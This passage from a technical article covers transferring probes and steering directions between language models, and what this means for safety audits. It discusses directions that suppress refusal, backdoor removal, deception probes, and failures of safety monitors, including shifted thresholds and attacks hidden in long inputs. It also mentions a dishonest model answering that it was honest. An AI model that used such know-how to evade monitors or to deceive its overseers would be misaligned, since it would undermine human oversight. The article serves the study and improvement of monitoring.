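| Steering direction | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Inner product of the two | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine of the angle between them | 1 | 0.8 |

The inner product is the amount by which steering raises the probe's score, and it is the same in both networks. The cosine also depends on the vectors' lengths, which A changes. Someone studying network 1 would conclude that a single direction both detects and changes the concept, while someone studying network 2 would find two directions about 37° apart. Murphy and Brostow make the same point about changes of basis within one model, where only the inner products between probes and steering vectors don't depend on the basis.

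Using the wrong rule can change which of two inputs a probe scores higher. Suppose the inputs have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1.5) in network 2. The correct probe, (2, 1), gives them scores of 2 and 1.5. Multiplying the original probe by A⁻¹ instead would give scores of 0.5 and 1.5, and the second input would seem to have more of the concept.

The two rules agree for every vector if A is a rotation or reflection, because then Aᵀ = A⁻¹. If A also changes the overall scale, the results still point the same way but have different lengths. For any other A, they point the same way only for certain vectors, such as (1, 0) in the example.

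The strength of a steering direction matters too. Multiplying by A⁻¹ gives the strength as well as the direction, but researchers often rescale the result and tune its strength again in the new model. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. A direction carried over at the wrong strength could therefore produce the wrong behaviour.

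Some common methods for finding these vectors satisfy the rules automatically. Many researchers steer with the mean difference Δμ, which is the average representation of texts with the concept minus the average of texts without it. Recomputing it in network 2 gives A⁻¹Δμ, which matches the steering rule. The Fisher discriminant Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance within classes, is a probe that gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot. Recomputing it in network 2 gives AᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ, which matches the probe rule.

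In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a range of directions between these two in three language models. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering directions in every model lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did. When the side effect on unrelated text was held equal, the best probe for truthfulness shifted the model's preference towards true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. Reusing a probe for steering can therefore work poorly even within one model.

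### How do researchers find the map?

By the theorem, a map exists between two equivalent models. At the last layer, if the models also have the same outputs, we can compute it from their unembeddings. At other layers, or for models with different vocabularies, researchers need to run the same texts through both models, collect a pair of vectors for each text, and fit a map from one set of vectors to the other. Many use ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large entries in the map's matrix.

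A map between models of different widths has no inverse, so researchers fit one map in each direction. They use the forward map to carry a steering direction from the source model to the target. To carry a probe, they use the backward map to convert the target's activations into the source's coordinates, then apply the original probe there. This is equivalent to multiplying the probe by the transpose of the backward map. Most fitted maps also include a constant shift. A steering direction is a difference between two states, so the shift cancels, and in a probe it only moves the threshold.

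The choice of texts matters because the data determine the map only along directions in which the source network's activations vary. Suppose the texts in the example change only the first coordinate of network 1's activations. Ridge regression with a small penalty then sets the undetermined part of the matrix to zero, so it maps the steering direction (1, 1) to about (0.5, 0) instead of (0.5, 1).

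### Transfers within a model family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between smaller and larger models of the same family on general internet text. They trained each pair of maps to reproduce the other model's activations and to undo each other. To test a map, they ran a text through the early layers of one model, converted the activations, and finished in the later layers of the other. The table gives the resulting loss in next-token prediction:

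| Models and layers | Small model alone | Large model alone | Start in small, finish in large | Start in large, finish in small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 3, and Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 6, and GPT-2 medium, layer 10 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, and Gemma-2-9B, layer 33 | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The hybrids still predict text fairly well, but none beats even the smaller of its two models. A linear map therefore loses information that the later layers need.

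Averaged over eight classification datasets, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model was about as accurate on the larger model's converted activations as a probe trained on the larger model itself.

Chen and colleagues tested steering on the Gemma models. For each of several European languages, they computed a direction from the difference between the model's average activations on text in that language and in English, then used it to make the model answer English prompts in that language. Directions carried to another model worked on average, but for individual languages they tended to work either about as well as the receiving model's own directions or hardly at all.

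Transfer worked better for more common languages. The fitting data may have contained too little text in the rarer languages to determine the map for them, or the models may represent those languages less similarly. Refitting the map with more text in the rarer languages would help distinguish these explanations.

Chen and colleagues also carried whole sparse autoencoders between models. They used the probe rule for the weights that detect a feature and the steering rule for the weights that write it back. Autoencoders carried from the smaller to the larger Gemma model left 21–42% of the variance unexplained. Even so, on the Pythia pair, starting from a carried autoencoder saved 30–50% of the computation needed to train a new one to high accuracy.

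In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that models trained on the same data with the same tokeniser represent different parts of one universal space of features. If both models also activate the same features equally strongly, a linear map can relate their states. They fitted maps between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens from a large public text collection, adding chat data for the versions trained to follow instructions. They then carried a direction that suppresses refusals of harmful requests from one model to the other. It had about the same effect as the receiving model's own direction, although the test used only 15 responses at each steering strength.

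Unlike the steering rule, their procedure adds the map's constant shift to the carried vector. The shift is the same for every concept, so it can't contain information about refusal, but it could change the steering's strength or side effects.

Linear maps have not always worked as well. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues transferred directions that control refusal and remove backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's team mainly used a nonlinear map and had mixed or negative results with linear ones.

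*VERS* (2026) covers the widest range of model sizes. A direction from Qwen3-1.7B shortened the reasoning of every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to one with 235 billion parameters, and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt. The researchers tuned the direction's strength separately for each model. They also tried to reuse a pair of tools that turn the small model's activations into written explanations and back. The rebuilt activations explained 63% of the variance on the small model, but only 33–39% on two larger models. A map between models can therefore preserve a useful direction while losing much of the other information in the activations.

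### Do probes transfer better than steering directions?

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported that linear maps can carry steering directions between language models, and that the same map works for several concepts. But to compare how well probes and steering directions transfer, researchers need to carry both between the same models.

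Sadeghi and Becker did this with the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used layers a little under halfway through each model and fitted maps on 12,800 sentences and half-sentences from Wikipedia. Six ordered pairs of models and two concepts gave 12 comparisons.

A probe's score is how often a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so chance is 50%. If the target's own probe scores 97% and a carried probe scores 90%, the carried probe keeps 40/47, or 85%, of the above-chance performance. Carried probes kept between 81% and 91% in all 12 comparisons. Carried mean differences had between 44% and 93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean differences. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, this share was lower than the share kept by the carried probe.

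This is only a tendency. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker had defined a share of at least 80% as strong and one below 50% as weak. Nine comparisons were inconclusive, mostly because the steering direction's share was between 50% and 80%. In two others, both vectors transferred strongly. The probe transferred strongly and the steering direction weakly in only one comparison. The 12 comparisons all use the same three models, so they aren't independent.

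The measure of probe performance may exaggerate the difference between probes and steering, because the target model's own probes score close to the maximum. On a scale that corrects for this, carried probes kept 65–79% of performance, which is still more than steering kept in nine of the 12 comparisons. Poor maps may also cause some of the loss in steering. The maps explained 48–70% of the variance on held-out Wikipedia text, but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

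In theory, too, we should expect steering to transfer less well than probes at intermediate layers. A probe reads only states that real inputs produce, so it must transfer if a linear map relates the two models' states on those inputs. Steering can create states that no real input produces, and its effect depends on how later layers process them. Two models could match on every real input and still produce different outputs from a steered state. This can't happen at the last layer, because only an inner product and a softmax follow it.

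### Can better fitting data make transfers work?

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) varied the texts used to fit the map. They studied 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gave up to 110 ordered pairs. The maps connected layers halfway through the models for refusal and three-quarters of the way through for the other tasks. The exception was one large model in which only a later layer worked for refusal.

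They carried a steering direction for refusal, a direction used to score candidate answers by correctness, and a sentiment probe. For the two directions, the table gives the carried direction's effect as a share of the effect of the target model's own direction. For the sentiment probe, it gives accuracy. The target models' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%, and guessing would give 50%.

| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correct answers, science exam (ARC) | Correct answers, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
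|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus unlabelled texts of the kind the direction is for | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

A negative share means the answers were worse than without the direction. For refusal, the extra texts were harmful and harmless requests, and 16 of each were enough for the carried direction to recover 102% on average.

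Armstrong and colleagues used the steering rule even for the directions used only to read activations. This is appropriate here because they built those directions from mean differences in both the source and target models.

They explain the results by how well the fitting texts cover the direction. Let δᵢ be the direction's component along the i-th main axis of the source's activations, sᵢ the total squared variation of the fitting data along that axis, and λ the ridge penalty. The coverage score is

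c = √(Σ [sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ)]² δᵢ²) / ‖δ‖

For the direction (1, 1), if s₁ is 99 times the penalty and s₂ is zero, c is 0.99/√2, or 0.70. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the two models are linearly related on all the relevant texts, apart from random noise, the angle θ between the expected carried direction and the target's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

Here κ is the most that the true map stretches any direction, divided by how much it stretches this one. For a rotation, κ is 1, so the coverage of 0.88 from ordinary questions allows an angle of up to 28°, and the 0.995 from the enlarged set allows up to 6°. If κ is 3, a coverage of 0.88 puts no limit on the angle. In practice, refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

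The 102% result for refusal is weaker evidence of shared structure than it seems. Suppose two models had unrelated representations, except that each separated harmful requests from harmless ones along some direction. A map fitted only on such requests could predict only how the target's activations depend on whether a request is harmful. It would therefore send almost any source direction to the target's refusal direction or its opposite.

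As a control, Armstrong and colleagues carried random directions through the map fitted on ordinary questions, and these recovered at most 1%. They did not carry random directions through the enlarged map, which would be a better control for the 102%. The 54% from ordinary questions is therefore better evidence of what the models share.

Carrying a refusal direction to another model also doesn't reduce the labelling needed, since a direction that Armstrong and colleagues built in the target from the same 32 requests recovered 97%. Carrying was more useful for judging answers. With 200 unlabelled exam questions, a carried direction recovered 88% of the target's own improvement, while the best direction they could build in the target without labels made the answers worse.

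According to Armstrong and colleagues, a 2026 study by Syed mapped a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families and found that random control directions changed behaviour about as much as the mapped one.

Armstrong and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Agarwal, who reported that steering across architectures works for most concepts above about 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that. But in Armstrong and colleagues' study, steering the two smallest target models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, through the enlarged map recovered 97% and 102% of the effect of each model's own refusal steering. Differences in the fitting data might explain some of this disagreement.

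The choice of steering strength might matter too. Agarwal measured a win rate at a chosen strength, as Pinto notes in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026). Pinto compared the effects of steering directions on the same models in ordinary chat and working as agents. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the effect was larger in agents than in chat at some strengths and smaller at others, so a comparison at a single strength can mislead.

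### Is a rotation enough?

If two models differ only by a rotation, the two rules are the same, so researchers don't need to distinguish probes from steering directions. Murphy and Brostow tested this with one vector for each word. At a chosen layer, a word's vector points in the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. This vector is a gradient, so it follows the probe rule, but Murphy and Brostow also used it for steering.

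They compared 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families, with about 1 to 13 billion parameters. For each pair they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to carry the vectors of 300 others. They then compared the side effects of a carried vector with those of the receiving model's own vector. For example, steering towards "dog" should make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor". The table gives the rank correlation between the two sets of side effects across 2,499 other words:

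| Depth in the model | Rotation | Best linear map |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 87% | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The rotation's correlation is 92% of the linear map's at both depths. This means the side effects follow a similar pattern, not that the steering is 92% as strong. Most of the linear map's advantage comes from rescaling individual axes. When Murphy and Brostow combined the rotation with a rescaling based on each model's own covariance, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.77.

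Much less transferred between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text. Murphy and Brostow carried word vectors from 23 language models into 19 such classifiers. A carried vector raised its class's score, relative to the other classes, by 3.10, which is 23% of the 13.5 produced by the classifier's own vector. From classifiers to language models, the figures were 3.11 and 15.7, or 20%. The best linear maps reached only 27% and 23%, so restricting the maps to rotations can't be the main reason for the loss.

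About two-thirds of the increase in the classifiers also went to closely related classes. A carried vector for one dog breed, for instance, might mostly make the classifier favour dogs in general. This fits the earlier evidence that vision and language models share broad categories more than fine distinctions.

Transfer worked much better into Qwen3-VL, a model trained on paired images and text. Rotated vectors from language models changed the object the model identified in 87% of tests, compared with 99% for its own vectors. The two experiments measure different things, so we can't compare their percentages directly, but Qwen3-VL's training on images may well explain part of the difference.

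Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, transplanted whole states instead of directions. For example, they gave one model the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its state at "Germany" with another model's state at "France", rotated and uniformly rescaled. The answer changed from "Berlin" to "Paris". Across 12 models from eight families, the median success rate was 41%, compared with 55% when the new state came from the receiving model itself. Maps more flexible than a rotation and rescaling rarely did better.

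Cheng and colleagues rotated states from one model to a second and then to a third, which kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of rotating them directly from the first to the third. When they reduced each model to its 256 main directions of variation before fitting the rotation, it kept a median of 74%. Much of what transfers therefore lies in a relatively small part of the space.

### Why don't these successes test the theorem?

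The linear theorem doesn't cover most of these experiments. They use intermediate layers instead of the last one, and models that clearly make different predictions. For example, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M have losses of 3.60 and 3.14. Llama, Qwen and Gemma don't have the same vocabulary, so we can't compare their predictions token by token.

The successes are therefore evidence of universality beyond what the theorem explains, and the failures don't count against the theorem. Successful transfer also requires much less than the theorem guarantees, because a map only has to send one steering direction to roughly the right direction in the other model, whereas the theorem relates every direction.

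Some work comes closer to a test. Sadeghi and Becker cite a 2026 study by Gorbett and Jana, who mapped one model's final states to another's so that the second model's output layer could decode them. The study used the right layer, but its models did not make equal predictions. Distillation can produce models with nearly equal predictions. Students trained to match a teacher's logits kept concepts that linear probes could read, but those experiments trained new probes on the students instead of reusing the teacher's.

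A direct test would use two models with the same width and vocabulary and nearly identical logits, such as a teacher and a student of the same architecture. Researchers would compute A from the unembeddings, without fitting it, and carry a probe w from the teacher to the student as Aᵀw. For each input, the theory predicts that the two probes' scores differ by exactly

w·(Lᵀ)⁻¹e(x)

where e(x) is again the difference between the models' log-ratios, and L contains the teacher's unembedding differences for the d outputs used to compute A. This predicts which probes will transfer well. A probe should do badly if its score depends on directions that the unembeddings barely distinguish, because there a small difference in logits allows a large difference in embeddings.

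To test steering this way, researchers would have to check the effect on outputs other than those d. By construction, adding A⁻¹v to the student's embedding changes the log-ratios of those d outputs by exactly as much as adding v does in the teacher, even if the two models' embeddings are unrelated.

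## What can a safety audit of one model show about another?

Safety auditors use behavioural tests, probes and inspection of a model's workings to draw conclusions about its dispositions, such as whether it would deceive its users or help with a dangerous task. Audits take a lot of work and developers release new models often, so it would help if the findings about one model also held for the next.

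Whether a safety audit's findings carry over to another model depends on the kind of finding. The table lists four kinds and what happens to each. A monitor here is a probe that flags any input whose score reaches a threshold.

| Finding about model 1 | If model 2 makes equal predictions on every input | If the models only agree closely on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can read a concept | Holds at the last layer, given the diversity condition | Often holds, but needs a test |
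| A monitor's threshold gives a known rate of false alarms | Holds at the last layer if we convert the probe with the exact map | Often fails |
| A circuit causes a behaviour | The behaviour is the same, but the circuit may differ | Both may differ |
| A dangerous behaviour is absent | Holds, and we don't need the theorem to know it | Unknown wherever the models might differ |

### The circularity problem

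Suppose auditors conclude that model 1 never helps with a certain dangerous task, and the developer wants to apply this conclusion to model 2. If we know that the two models make equal predictions on every prompt, we can conclude that model 2 doesn't help either, without considering representations. Otherwise, we can't use the theorem, because its premise may be false for exactly the prompts we care about.

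More testing reduces the uncertainty but can't eliminate it. If two models behave alike on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts, we can be 95% confident that they differ on fewer than 0.03% of such prompts. At a million such requests a day, they could still differ on almost 300. A behaviour that depends on a rare trigger might not appear in the sample.

For inputs that the training data cover well, premises 1 and 2 of the identifiability argument imply that two models make equal predictions, so no one has to compare them. But dangerous behaviour often involves unusual inputs. Developers also use different data for safety training, so chat models from different companies don't have the same optimum.

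### What does the theorem add when predictions are equal?

The theorem also shows that linear probes of the last layer carry over between the models. If a probe detects false statements in model 1, model 2 has a corresponding probe, which we couldn't conclude from equal behaviour alone.

This is less useful to an auditor than it sounds. Since the embedding is a linear function of the log-ratios r(x), a last-layer probe w has the score

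w·f(x) = (L⁻¹w)·r(x)

which is a fixed weighted sum of log-probabilities. Anyone who can see those log-probabilities can compute the score without access to the activations. Auditors look inside a model in the hope of finding something that its outputs don't reveal, and the last layer contains nothing of that kind. If a model represents a plan to deceive only in its middle layers, the theorem doesn't cover it.

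The all-or-none result of Marconato and colleagues has a related limit, because the probes it covers recover only the model's own answers. A dishonest model might answer "yes" to the question "Was your last reply honest?", and the probe would then output "yes" too.

### Do safety monitors work on independently trained models?

Real models don't make equal predictions, so whether monitors transfer has to be tested. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each activation vector by its angles to the vectors of several hundred reference texts, which avoids fitting a map between models. Every model processes the same reference texts, so a probe trained on one model's angles can also be used on another's.

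For safety monitoring, the probe had to predict whether a separate classifier would label a model's reply unsafe. The table shows the AUC, the chance that a random unsafe example scores higher than a random safe one, so guessing gives 50%. The first two rows are averages over six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The other rows are for models outside those families.

| Model and probe | BeaverTails prompts | Toxic-chat prompts |
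|---|---|---|
| Six models, own probe | 94.9% | 87.5% |
| Six models, carried probe | 86.4% | 83.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B, carried probe | 79.2% | 87.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, carried probe | 63.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, carried probe | 57.5% | 66.9% |

The outside families are the cleaner test, because five of the six models had a relative among the possible sources. But the BeaverTails figures for these families are uncertain, because at most 4.8% of the replies were unsafe. Losses were also larger when Bakker and Louizos measured how many unsafe replies the probes caught at a fixed false-alarm rate.

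Rotation preserves angles but stretching doesn't, so this method could fail even for two linearly equivalent models. Its partial success is therefore evidence that the models agree more than the theorem implies. However, a probe that predicts whether a model will solve a mathematics problem scored only 52.4% when transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached about 78.5%. The concept was linearly readable in both models, but the probe didn't transfer.

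*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports a higher figure for deception, using a similar method. A probe trained on one model family detected lies in two others with a mean AUC of 93.3%. The prompts told the models to lie, and the sets of facts were small. Nyoma warns that in related tests all the lies came from one role-play template while the honest prompts were short questions, so a probe could have learned to recognise the template. When both the model and the way of eliciting lies changed, the mean AUC fell to 82.1%.

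Deception probes often fail on new inputs even within one model. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) collects earlier findings that such probes had picked up on negation, the probability of a text, or its style. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for 16 types of deception, and only half were among the three best at detecting the type they were trained on. A perfect map between two models wouldn't solve this problem, since it would turn a negation detector in one into an equally good negation detector in the other.

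Current practice reflects these difficulties. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) studied lie detection in four language models and used a separate probe for each.

### Do monitors survive fine-tuning?

Results are mixed even for a model and its fine-tuned descendants, which should be a more favourable case because they start from the same weights and a probe trained on the original can often be applied to the descendants without any map.

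In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two chat models, froze the probes and then updated the models. The probes' AUC fell by at least 5 points in 43–54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in only 1–3% of cases when the weights were stored at lower precision. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so the concepts were still readable but along different directions.

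In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) took probes that detected harmful requests in four base models, applied them unchanged to two successors of each, and found almost no loss in performance. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°, but on the main test the AUC changed by only −1.1 to +2.7 points.

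Such a turn can do little harm. For example, suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves whose centres are three standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of 98.3%. If the direction turns by 30° and nothing else changes, the old probe's scores keep cos 30°, or 87%, of that separation, and the AUC falls only to 96.7%.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Duan's monitors had large drops in 57% of cases for private information, 36% for harmful requests and only 8% for the monitor trained on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. Tsatsos also trained on XSTest, and chose the best layer for each model, whereas Duan averaged over six fixed layers.

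A stable AUC also doesn't mean that a probe detects the right thing. On a different set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of requests that sounded harmful but weren't.

### Why do thresholds fail when probes still work?

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether a threshold will still work after their values change. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 1%. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the AUC stays the same but the false-positive rate rises to about 9%.

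Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect in 18 comparisons of public models before and after an update. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update and kept it fixed afterward. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and at least halved in another, while the AUC changed by at most 0.6 points. In the worst case, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

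The one decrease is more worrying for safety. Between two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the monitor flagged far fewer prompts, both harmful and harmless, and the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%. The AUC barely changed, from 97.8% to 97.3%, so a developer who checked only the AUC could have missed the drop.

### Circuits and absent behaviours after fine-tuning

Causal findings are harder to transfer between models, even closely related ones. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that chat training strengthened an existing refusal mechanism in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, but that LLaMA 1 7B seemed to learn additional or different mechanisms. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, quoted in *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the training that turns a base model into an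 assistant.

A probe's success at detecting deception isn't evidence that the direction it uses causes deception. When Nyoma added this direction to a model's activations during honest answers, the model produced incoherent text instead of lies. Subtracting it during lies never made the model answer truthfully.

A behaviour that is absent at one stage of a model's training can appear by the next. In Goodfire's *probe based data attribution*, OLMo 2 7B learned during preference training to comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that the safety-related values of a later Olmo model grew stronger in one stage of post-training and weaker in the next. An audit after the earlier stage would have been out of date by release.

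Models have more similar refusal patterns when they come from the same pretraining run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that these patterns correlate at 0.984 between copies of one run, but at 0.811 across pretraining seeds.

### How to validate a carried monitor

Auditors need new interventions in the second model to support a claim about a circuit, and new behavioural tests to support a claim that a behaviour is absent. They can reuse more of the earlier work for a monitor if they check it in five steps.

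1. Fit the map on neutral text. A map fitted only on harmful and harmless requests can make two models look alike when they share little else. The neutral text should be broad enough to vary along the probe's direction, which the coverage score measures. If several source models are available, Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to choose among them without labels: put each source's converted activations into the target and see how much the target's predictions change. Choosing the source that changed them least raised the average recovery of refusal steering from 54% to 67%, where the best choice in hindsight would have given 80%.

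2. Test the carried probe on labelled data from the target model. For a deception monitor, these should be the target's own replies, because the two models may lie in different situations. With 100 deceptive replies, the measured detection rate is accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

3. Train a new probe on the target and compare. If the new probe works and the carried one doesn't, the concept is readable but the transfer failed, as with GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics. If neither works, a better map won't help. A classifier that sees only the words of the text is a useful third comparison, because it shows how much either probe adds. Often the new probe will simply be the better choice. In Armstrong and colleagues' study, a carried direction for judging exam answers was worth only about 25 labelled questions.

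4. Recalibrate the threshold on harmless prompts in the target model. Shire and Kim found that this restored the intended false-positive rate without any new labels. The number of prompts matters. If we set a 1% threshold using 1,000 prompts, the true rate will usually lie between 0.5% and 1.7%, and with 5,000 prompts it will lie between 0.7% and 1.3%. A good map doesn't make this step unnecessary. When Shire and Kim converted the updated models' activations with ridge regression, the AUC held up, but the false-positive rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. One likely reason is that regression shrinks its predictions towards the average. If a map captures 60% of the variance in the scores, a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts flags only about 0.13%, and it also misses more of the harmful ones.

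5. Test the monitor on shifted inputs, such as longer texts, other languages and other kinds of deception. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors for Qwen models that had learned from a different dataset flagged more than 30% of truthful replies when set to catch 90% of deceptive ones. Length alone can defeat a monitor that averages over tokens, because a harmful passage of 100 tokens makes up only 1% of a text of 10,000. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026*, Google DeepMind found that standard probes of this kind missed 99% of attacks in long inputs. Auditors should keep the threshold from step 4 for these tests, because a monitor in use has one threshold for every kind of input.
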